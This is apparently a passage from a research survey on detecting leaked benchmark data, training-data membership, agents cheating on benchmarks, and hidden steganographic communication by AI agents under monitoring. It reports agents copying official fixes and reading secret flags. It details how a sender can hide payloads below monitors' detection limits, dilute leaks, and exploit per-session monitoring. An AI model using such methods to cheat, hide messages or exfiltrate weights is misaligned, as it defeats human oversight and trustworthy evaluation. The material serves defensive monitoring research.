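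The method using Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a measure that counts shared character sequences. At the chosen thresholds, both methods caught about 96% to 97% of the plagiarised pairs, but the Llama method wrongly flagged 20% of the other pairs, while the character measure wrongly flagged 39%.

To check that the signal came from the source, Guo and colleagues replaced parts of the source with unrelated news text. The compression saving on the plagiarised passages grew with the amount of the source they kept. The saving on newly written passages stayed close to zero.

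Shared subject matter still causes many false alarms. On 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, a test based on the average saving per token flagged 62.9%. A classifier that used the whole distribution of savings across tokens flagged only two pairs, or 0.125%. Guo and colleagues note a trade-off between avoiding these false alarms and detecting real reuse. They also don't know whether some of the articles contain text copied from each other.

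An auditor who uses this method on a benchmark needs a language model that has not trained on the benchmark. Otherwise the model may already predict the leaked passage well, and giving it the held-out file would save few bits. Even then, the method cannot detect a leaked two-bit multiple-choice answer, because a model that can solve the question predicts the right letter without the file.

### Shared word sequences and planted strings

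The usual check for leaked benchmarks is *n-gram overlap*, which counts the short sequences that two texts share. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) applies it to 24 benchmarks and very large text collections. For each test question, it takes the 50-character stretch starting at every word and calculates the percentage of these stretches that occur in the collection. It labels a question clean if the result is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. It generally checks questions and not answers, because an answer may be a single number or letter.

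Overlap counts are faster than compression and produce a matching passage that anyone can inspect. Compression doesn't require choosing a sequence length, and its score gives more weight to long passages. Both methods miss paraphrases. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), earlier work by Yang and colleagues showed that paraphrased test questions evade n-gram checks and still inflate test scores. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out that translation also removes the overlap.

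Texts can also overlap heavily without any leak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured overlap in the Pile, a public training dataset with a separate test portion. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia test text also occurred in the training portion. For GitHub code, the figure was 76.9%. An overlap score therefore needs decoys as much as a compression score does.

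A *canary* is a distinctive string that a benchmark's creators plant in their data so that they can recognise it later. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches a 28-character canary to every item of a private test set and publishes the string with the benchmark's code. It checks an agent's logs for an exact match, ignoring capitalisation and extra spaces, and then for near matches in case a model has changed or dropped a character. If a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public code, the private set has probably leaked.

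The canary string ends in six characters that look like random hexadecimal digits. If they are random, they contain 24 bits, and an unrelated string would match them about once in 17 million tries. A compression test gives the same kind of guarantee when the innocent distribution is known, but checking for the canary requires no compressor. However, the canary only reveals copies that include it, so it misses an agent that copies just one solution from the file.

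Developers can also plant canaries in training data. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a 2019 method that ranks the model's perplexity on a planted random string against its perplexity on other random strings. Testers can generate as many of these decoys as necessary.

### Dividing by the zlib size

*Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest score is the model's *loss* on the text, which is its average code length per token. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they have trained on, but they also have a low loss on texts that are easy to predict.

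Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran into this problem in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), when they searched for memorised text in OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. Many repeated a phrase such as "I love you" or listed the numbers from 1 to 100.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" divides the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity on a text by the text's size after zlib compression. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-2 needs 100 bits for a repeated phrase, 100 for a memorised software licence and 900 for ordinary prose. zlib compresses repetition well, so it needs only 240 bits for the repeated phrase, but 3,600 for the licence and 4,000 for the prose. The ratios are about 0.42, 0.03 and 0.23. The licence has the lowest ratio because GPT-2 has memorised it and zlib has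 not.

Carlini and colleagues generated samples in three ways and inspected 100 high-ranking samples for each combination of generation method and score. They confirmed that text was memorised by searching the web and with OpenAI's help.

| How GPT-2 generated the samples | Memorised, ranked by perplexity | Memorised, ranked by zlib ratio |
|---|---|---|
| From an empty prompt | 9 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
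| With extra randomness at the start | 3 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| From short pieces of web text | 39 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

These figures measure how many alarms were correct, not how much of the memorised text the method found. The zlib ratio mostly found common material such as news headlines and licences. It found only one random-looking string, while comparisons with two smaller versions of GPT-2 found 13 and 10.

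### Later results on training data

The zlib ratio became a standard baseline, but it does poorly on randomly chosen documents. Duan and colleagues tested it on the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They took *members* (texts in the training data) from the Pile's training set and *non-members* from its test set, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had trained on them.

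Newer papers report similar results. *EL-MIA* (2025) covers sensitive details such as names. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tests models after extra training on a small dataset, which should make memorisation easier to detect. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does the same for models that fill in tokens over several passes instead of from left to right. The table shows how much dividing by the zlib size changes the AUROC.

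| Test | Loss alone | Loss divided by zlib size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Pythia 12B, Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| Pythia 12B, GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| Sensitive details, 1-billion-parameter model | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 0.579 | 0.593 |
| Fine-tuned diffusion language models | 0.498 | 0.488 |

Most of these results are close to chance, and the zlib size adds at most 0.014. Carlini's team chose from the most extreme of 200,000 samples, which favours text that occurs many times in the training data. The largest GPT-2 could reproduce web addresses that occurred at least 33 times in one training document, but not those that occurred 17 times or fewer. A typical document in the Pile may occur only once.

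Repetition also made training texts easier to detect in a controlled experiment. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters repeatedly on 56 short texts and held back 55 similar ones. Each text's score was the model's loss minus half of its average uncertainty. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily before training and separated completely after between eight and nine passes. On Duan's benchmark, where the models saw most texts about once, the same score had an average AUROC of only 0.60.

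Methods that use far more compute also have limits. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of models that were trained on that text and models that weren't. When models were trained for one pass over a typical amount of data, the AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the model. For one small model, training twice on half of the data raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

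### High scores from mismatched texts

Several earlier papers reported AUROCs around 0.8. As Hayes and colleagues explain, these papers used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. A detector could therefore score well by telling old texts from new ones.

Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by keeping the same models and replacing only the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The AUROC of the zlib ratio rose from 0.524 to 0.607, and that of a method that compares a model's loss with another model's loss rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

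*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the problem was widespread. The researchers built *blind* classifiers, which use only the texts and never query the model. These classifiers can't detect anything about training, so they should do no better than guessing, but they beat the best reported attack on all eight published test sets examined.

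On one of these sets, WikiMIA, the best attack detected 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate. A blind classifier based on word counts detected 94.7%, and checking the dates mentioned in each text detected 52.3%. Even scientific papers from consecutive months differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

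Das and colleagues show that these test sets can't be used to tell whether the attacks work, not that the attacks detect nothing. In the fine-tuning test with the AUROC of 0.593, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.493, so a difference in vocabulary probably doesn't explain the 0.593.

Decoys in a reference test can have the same fault. If the held-out questions are from 2026 and the decoys from 2023, a 2026 report with no leak will still share more names and expressions with the real set. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) controls for this kind of problem by repeating the test with a model trained on entirely different data and counting only the accuracy above that baseline. An auditor could likewise run the compression test on reports from a model that could not have seen the held-out file. If the real set still helps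 compress those reports more than the decoys do, the difference comes from the data rather than a leak.

### Testing a whole collection

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference can work on language models, but only with many documents at once. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.515 means that members and non-members differ on average by about 0.053 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, a test with a 1% false positive rate would need around 1,900 independent documents to detect this difference half the time.

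As with pair tests, pooling magnifies any mismatch between the groups. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested auditing methods on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. One method, which pools many membership scores, flagged the benchmarks MMLU and DROP as training data, although OLMo 2 had not trained on either. The training and test portions of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style even when they look interchangeable.

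Small changes to a text cause the opposite error, a missed leak. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts from scientific papers with tokens of similar meaning. At the same threshold, a loss score flagged 10% of texts the model had never trained on as training data, but only 2.5% of the altered texts.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild et al., 2024) uses compression to define what a model has memorised, instead of inferring it from the model's loss. The definition is based on the shortest prompt that makes the model output a given text exactly. The *adversarial compression ratio* is the length of the text divided by the length of that prompt, both in tokens. If the shortest prompt for a 100-token passage is eight tokens long, the ratio is 12.5.

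The ratio has no unit, but it can be converted into bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token in the prompt takes at most 15.6 bits to specify, so the eight-token prompt takes about 125 bits. Like any compressed size, this is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the passage's Kolmogorov complexity given the model.

A short prompt can make a model produce some texts it hasn't memorised, such as a list of the numbers from 1 to 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the ratio with that of an ordinary compressor such as gzip, which can't have memorised the text. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the search for a short prompt relies on GCG, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to improve a prompt. GCG may miss a short prompt that exists.

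In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure how much a model can store in total. They separate *unintended memorisation*, which is information about a specific dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the data. To rule out generalisation, they trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes.

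This capacity helps explain why membership inference is so hard. The models in Hayes's main experiments were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which leaves at most 0.18 bits of memorisation per token on average. For a text of 200 tokens, that is at most 36 bits, while the text's code length might be 700 bits, and code lengths might vary by hundreds of bits between texts. Memorisation isn't spread evenly, however. A passage that occurs hundreds of times in the training data can take up much more than the average, and these are the passages the zlib ratio found in GPT-2.

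### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can look up held-out answers it hasn't memorised. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of real bugs from public software projects. As OpenAI describes it, the model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds only if its change passes tests it can't see. But the official fix is often on the public web.

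In 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor examined *trajectories*, or step-by-step records of an agent's actions, from Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 Max. In 57% of them, the agent found the official fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's version history, included with the task, and extracted the later change that fixed the bug.

The problem also occurs outside coding. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 records. In these tasks, an agent proves it has broken into a system by submitting a secret string called a flag. With the standard prompt, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, and counting these as failures lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Some agents searched for published solutions, and others read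 the flag from the test system's files.

The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

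A compressor couldn't have found the cheating in the cybersecurity tasks from the submissions alone, because an honest agent would submit the same flag. The evidence was in the records of what the agents read and did. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such evidence into three levels: a search result link that reveals the benchmark's name, a page that contains material from the question, and a page that contains both the question and its answer.

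The copied software fixes are better suited to compression, with the official fix as h and the agent's submission as y. Any correct fix for the same bug resembles the official one, so the controls should be correct submissions from agents without access to the web or the version history, not decoys. This would work for a fix of several hundred lines but not for a one-character fix, where every correct solution would be identical.

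For short answers, planting false information is more promising than compression. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* checks whether an agent's score follows a correct value supplied during the run or a matched incorrect one. An auditor could similarly place a fake answer key where only a cheating agent would look. If an honest agent would give each planted wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of matching all ten planted answers is one in ten billion, even though each answer is a single letter.

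## Detection when the sender adapts

A planted answer key catches a cheating agent only if the agent doesn't suspect a trap. Most of the detectors described so far have a similar weakness, because researchers usually tested them on senders that weren't trying to evade them. A sender that knows how the monitor works can change its encoding, and the monitor can then change its test.

### A bound on the error rates

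Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's decision as a choice between two probability distributions. Innocent outputs follow a distribution P, and outputs with a payload follow another distribution, Q. The *relative entropy* between them is

D = Σ P(x) log2(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. It equals the average number of extra bits that an innocent output takes when one encodes it with the ideal code for Q instead of the ideal code for P. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero.

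Let a be the false positive rate and b the share of hidden messages that the detector misses. Cachin's bound is d(a,b) ≤ D, with

d(a,b) = a log2(a / (1−b)) + (1−a) log2((1−a) / b)

This quantity is zero for a detector that flags innocent outputs and outputs with a payload at the same rate, and it grows as the two error rates shrink. The proof uses the fact that processing data can't increase the relative entropy between two distributions. A detector turns each output into one of two answers, "alarm" or "no alarm". The relative entropy between its answers to innocent outputs and its answers to outputs with a payload is d(a,b), so d(a,b) can't exceed D. This holds whether the detector uses compressed size, a neural network or a human reader.

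Suppose the relative entropy between ordinary messages and those carrying a payload is 0.01 bits per message, and the messages are independent, so the relative entropies add. A false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% require a total relative entropy, d, of about 3.21 bits, so the monitor needs at least 321 messages. A detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most about 2.7% of payloads from a single message.

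A payload can be large even when the relative entropy is small. Suppose an agent opens 56% of its messages with "Done" and the rest with "Finished". If hidden bits decide the opening, each word appears half the time. The relative entropy is then only about 0.01 bits per message, but each message carries one hidden bit, so the sender could pass on about 300 bits before any detector reached those error rates. The best test here counts the openings and needs about 900 messages, well above the lower bound of 321. The monitor would also have to know which words to count.

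The result also depends on which outputs count as innocent. Cachin points out that a message encrypted with a one-time pad looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden if people normally send each other random bits. But no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits, and a company can likewise restrict what its agents write. If every status report has to follow a fixed template, a sender hiding a payload has few innocent outputs to imitate.

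### Why a payload need not add complexity

Contrary to Shportko's theorem, a hidden message doesn't have to make a text more complex, because ordinary text from a language model already contains many random choices.

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In a reply of 500 tokens that average one bit of entropy each, this random choice contributes about 500 bits. The reply's code length under the model is therefore about 500 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity given the model and the prompt is roughly the same. An encrypted payload looks like random bits. If the sender uses 500 bits of payload instead of random bits to choose the tokens, the reply is as varied and as hard to compress as before.

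If replies that carry a payload follow the model's own distribution exactly, D is zero. Any compressor then produces the same distribution of compressed sizes for these replies as for innocent ones, so every threshold flags both at the same rate. Schemes that achieve this exist in theory, provided that the sender and receiver share a secret key and know the exact distribution of innocent outputs.

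The second condition is hard to meet for photographs. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, calls existing statistical models of images very inaccurate and asks how anyone could know that a real scheme was perfect. The condition is more realistic for text from a language model, because whoever runs the model can calculate the probability of every token.

However, an agent doesn't normally control the random numbers, because the model calculates the probabilities and separate software makes the draw. A model that hides a message of its own accord must change the probabilities, which leaves a difference that a detector could in principle find. The monitor would need to know what the model would have written without a hidden message. This is hard when someone has fine-tuned the model to leak secrets. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports that classical steganalysis can't distinguish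 such a model from one with harmless fine-tuning.

### The square-root law

An agent that writes more has more room for a payload, but it also gives the monitor more evidence. Ker works out how these effects balance in a simple case where the cover is n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability p. A payload of m bits uses about m of these positions, chosen at random, and each used position is 1 with a different probability, q.

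If q is larger than p, the expected number of ones rises by m(q − p). Chance alone makes the count vary by an amount proportional to √n. If m grows faster than √n, the excess eventually becomes much larger than this variation, and the error rates of a monitor that counts the ones go to zero. If m grows more slowly than √n, the total relative entropy, which is roughly proportional to m²/n, goes to zero. Cachin's bound then rules out any useful detector.

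A sender who wants to keep the risk of detection constant can hide only ten times as much information in a hundred times as much text. If 100 bits are safe among 10,000 word choices, 1,000 bits are safe among a million, so the safe rate falls from one bit per 100 choices to one per 1,000. A monitor that keeps all the evidence and knows what to measure will eventually detect an agent that runs for months and hides bits at a constant rate.

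A sender can pass on more bits before detection by slowing down. Halving the share of messages that carry a bit reduces the average relative entropy per message to about a quarter. In the example with 0.01 bits, the minimum rises from 321 messages to about 1,284. The sender passes on 642 bits before reaching it, twice as many as at the faster rate. Similar dilution explains why Cabuk's test mostly failed once web traffic filled half of each window.

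Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before. Such covers are somewhat closer to text, though still far from prose. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real hiding methods and found that the performance of the detectors of the time followed the law. Ker adds that the secret key telling the receiver where to look must grow at least in proportion to the payload, which makes the sender's task harder.

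The law doesn't apply to a sender who matches the innocent distribution exactly, because the safe payload then grows in proportion to the text's length. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) considers such a match unattainable for digital media because nobody knows their distribution perfectly. But *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can write the cover, rather than alter a finished one, can hide more than the law allows. Agents are in this position because they write their own text. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt" because whether it holds depends on which hiding methods one considers realistic.

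A monitor loses much of its advantage if it starts over with each session. With 0.01 bits per message and ten messages per session, a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most about 10% of the sessions that carry a payload. Ghanem warns that current methods largely miss payloads spread across sessions, and expects a "detection-capacity frontier", a hidden bit rate below which a monitor without access to the models does no better than chance. If the sender uses an imperfect code at a constant rate, any such frontier must fall as the number of rounds grows.

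### Experiments with adapting senders

In 2023, Zillien and Wendzel tested network detectors against slightly modified versions of a timing channel. The modified channels bypassed or greatly weakened several widely cited detectors, including Cabuk's compression score. High detection rates on a known channel, such as those Cabuk reported, are therefore poor evidence that a detector will catch close variants of that channel.

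Zillien and Wendzel also proposed an improved score, a version of Cabuk's ε-similarity. Their work shows that a defender can adapt to a new channel after seeing it, but not how well the improved score would work if the sender changed the channel again. A defender monitoring AI agents may also never see an example of the code they missed.

Access to the monitor's detector also helps the sender. In image steganography, a sender can spread a payload over many pictures and use a detector to decide how much to put in each. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier work in which the sender and the monitor used the same detector. The safe payload grew roughly as n^0.85 for up to 16,000 images, faster than the n^0.5 given by the square-root law. At that rate, a sender with a hundred times as many images could hide about 50 times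 as much data, compared with ten times under the square-root law. This is probably because the detector's score for some images hardly changes whatever is hidden in them.

When the two sides used different detectors, the safe payload was generally smaller and grew more slowly with the number of images, no matter who had the better detector. A monitor therefore benefits from keeping its compressor, cleaning steps and features secret, although a sender who can observe many alarms may still work out some of these details.

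### Logging the random choices

A company that runs the model can remove the randomness that a payload would replace. Sampling software derives its random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and with the same model, prompt and seed, it should choose the same tokens. The company can log the seed, replay the prompt on a trusted machine and compare the two texts. Knowing the seed leaves almost only one possible innocent reply instead of many. An innocent reply therefore takes hardly any bits to describe given the model, prompt and seed, whereas a payload has to add some.

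*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for an attacker who controls the server that runs a model. The attacker tries to smuggle out the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, inside ordinary replies. Replays aren't exact, because computers round differently when they add numbers in a different order, so two tokens with nearly equal scores can swap places. The check has to tolerate these differences, which leaves a little room for a payload.

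With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check cut the information an attacker could leak to less than 0.5%. Leaking a one-terabyte model through one terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one. By then the model may have lost much of its value, or the company may have found the intruder. Rinberg and colleagues give the false positive rate as below 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their introduction.

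If a single suspicious token triggers an alarm, even the lower rate of 0.01% per token produces about seven false alarms in 70,000 tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried a rule that raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's method classes as dangerous. Within 250 responses, it flagged at least 98% of the innocent series of responses. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

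Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine it with a running score that starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often innocent responses contain one, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets using earlier responses only. With the invented values q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other response halves it. If one response in ten is suspicious, the average factor is 1, so innocent traffic doesn't raise the expected score. If half of the responses are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 responses.

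The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each for mismatches that are harder to explain by rounding than the last, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This bound applies even if the monitor checks after every response, whereas the 2^−t guarantee for codes covers only a single look at the data. The 1% bound requires the prompts, model and hardware to stay the same as during a calibration period in which the server was known to be honest.

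The researchers tested four models on 1,000 simulated series of 250 responses each. A weaker sender, who didn't know the seeds, triggered an alarm in every series, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. The monitor raised no false alarms. The table shows how often the monitor caught a stronger sender who knew the seeds, with the hidden bits per token in brackets.

| Model | Slow leak | Medium leak | Fast leak |
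|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

About 1.7% of the last two models' tokens differed between innocent runs and replays, compared with about 0.5% for the first two, so a payload was easier to hide. The simulated series all drew on the same 250 test responses per setting, so the results may not carry over to other prompts or servers.

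At 0.03 bits per token, the fast leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B would need more than 260 trillion tokens to transmit a one-terabyte model. But over the roughly 70,000 tokens of the test, the sender could pass on about 2,100 bits without triggering an alarm, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

Seed checks don't help when the model itself is the sender. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. If a coding agent puts hints for a later copy of itself into a progress report, a trusted replay with the same model and prompt will reproduce the hints. The check also requires the weights and the seeds, which a monitor of another company's agents doesn't have.

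### Paraphrasing the messages

A company can have a trusted model reword every message before it reaches the recipient. Rewording helps against an agent that hides information in its choice of words, whatever random numbers the software uses. Shportko estimates that paraphrasing nearly triples the text the colour code needs to carry the same payload. Paraphrasing also seemed to break the covert code in Denamganaï's market.

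Neither code was designed to survive paraphrasing. Ghanem cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which hidden coordination emerged from badly specified rewards and could survive paraphrasing. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the facts, so it also keeps any code that depends on which facts the agent mentions. A paraphraser can also change little in prices, file names and program code.

Paraphrasing a message removes the evidence of a hidden payload along with the payload itself, so a monitor should run its compression tests on the original messages and deliver only the paraphrased ones.

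### Combining several signals

Cachin's bound shows how much a monitor could gain by combining several kinds of evidence, as Ghanem proposes. If a code leaves 0.01 bits of relative entropy per message in the wording and an independent 0.02 bits in the timing, the minimum number of messages needed for a 1% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate falls from 321 using the wording alone to 107 using both.

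The gain disappears if the sender uses only one of these channels. The other channels then contain no evidence, and including them adds noise to the combined score. Faber found no reliable combination of network detectors even when the sender did not adapt.

Ghanem proposes testing the combined detector against an opponent that keeps rewriting its code in response to what the detector has learned. The detector would never face a code from its own training data, and the results would show how its performance changed from round to round. This would be better than measuring a single detection rate, but Ghanem has not run the test yet.

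### When a few bits are enough

Most of these defences slow the sender. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this may not reduce the harm. The argument starts from a problem that Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, which sends a bill to the program's owner and could hide some of the data in the exact amount. If the customer can't close this channel, Lampson advises reducing its capacity as far as possible.

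A small leak from an ordinary program probably does little damage because the program doesn't favor any part of the data, but a capable agent can pick out the most damaging fact. If the owner is also an agent and both can work out which fact matters most, they don't need to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on what the signal refers to. One bit may then be enough to reveal that someone has a particular illness or is likely to default on a loan.

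According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked information also limits the harm only under at least one of three conditions:

- the sender doesn't act strategically;
- the agents lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact.

The third condition often holds when the harm depends on leaking many bits. A thief needs a large part of a model's weights, so slowing the leak by a factor of 200 is valuable. For Ghanem's bidders, who need only a few bits, the same reduction might just delay the agreement. The second condition is hard to ensure because agents trained on similar text know many of the same things.

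Schroeder de Witt also argues that more capable models will favour the senders, because better monitors mainly help to detect and reduce hidden communication, while better agents can do more with whatever capacity remains. No experiments support this argument, and it may understate a company's control over its own agents, since the company decides what they see, remember and do. It is more convincing where agents belong to different companies and no one has that control.

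The alternative is to limit what agents can achieve together. In Lampson's example, the customer could calculate the bill and let the owner accept or reject it, so the service couldn't hide information in the amount. Sellers in a procurement auction have to state prices, which can carry hidden bits. The buyer can still limit the cost of collusion, however many bits the sellers exchange, by rejecting every bid above its own estimate of a fair price.
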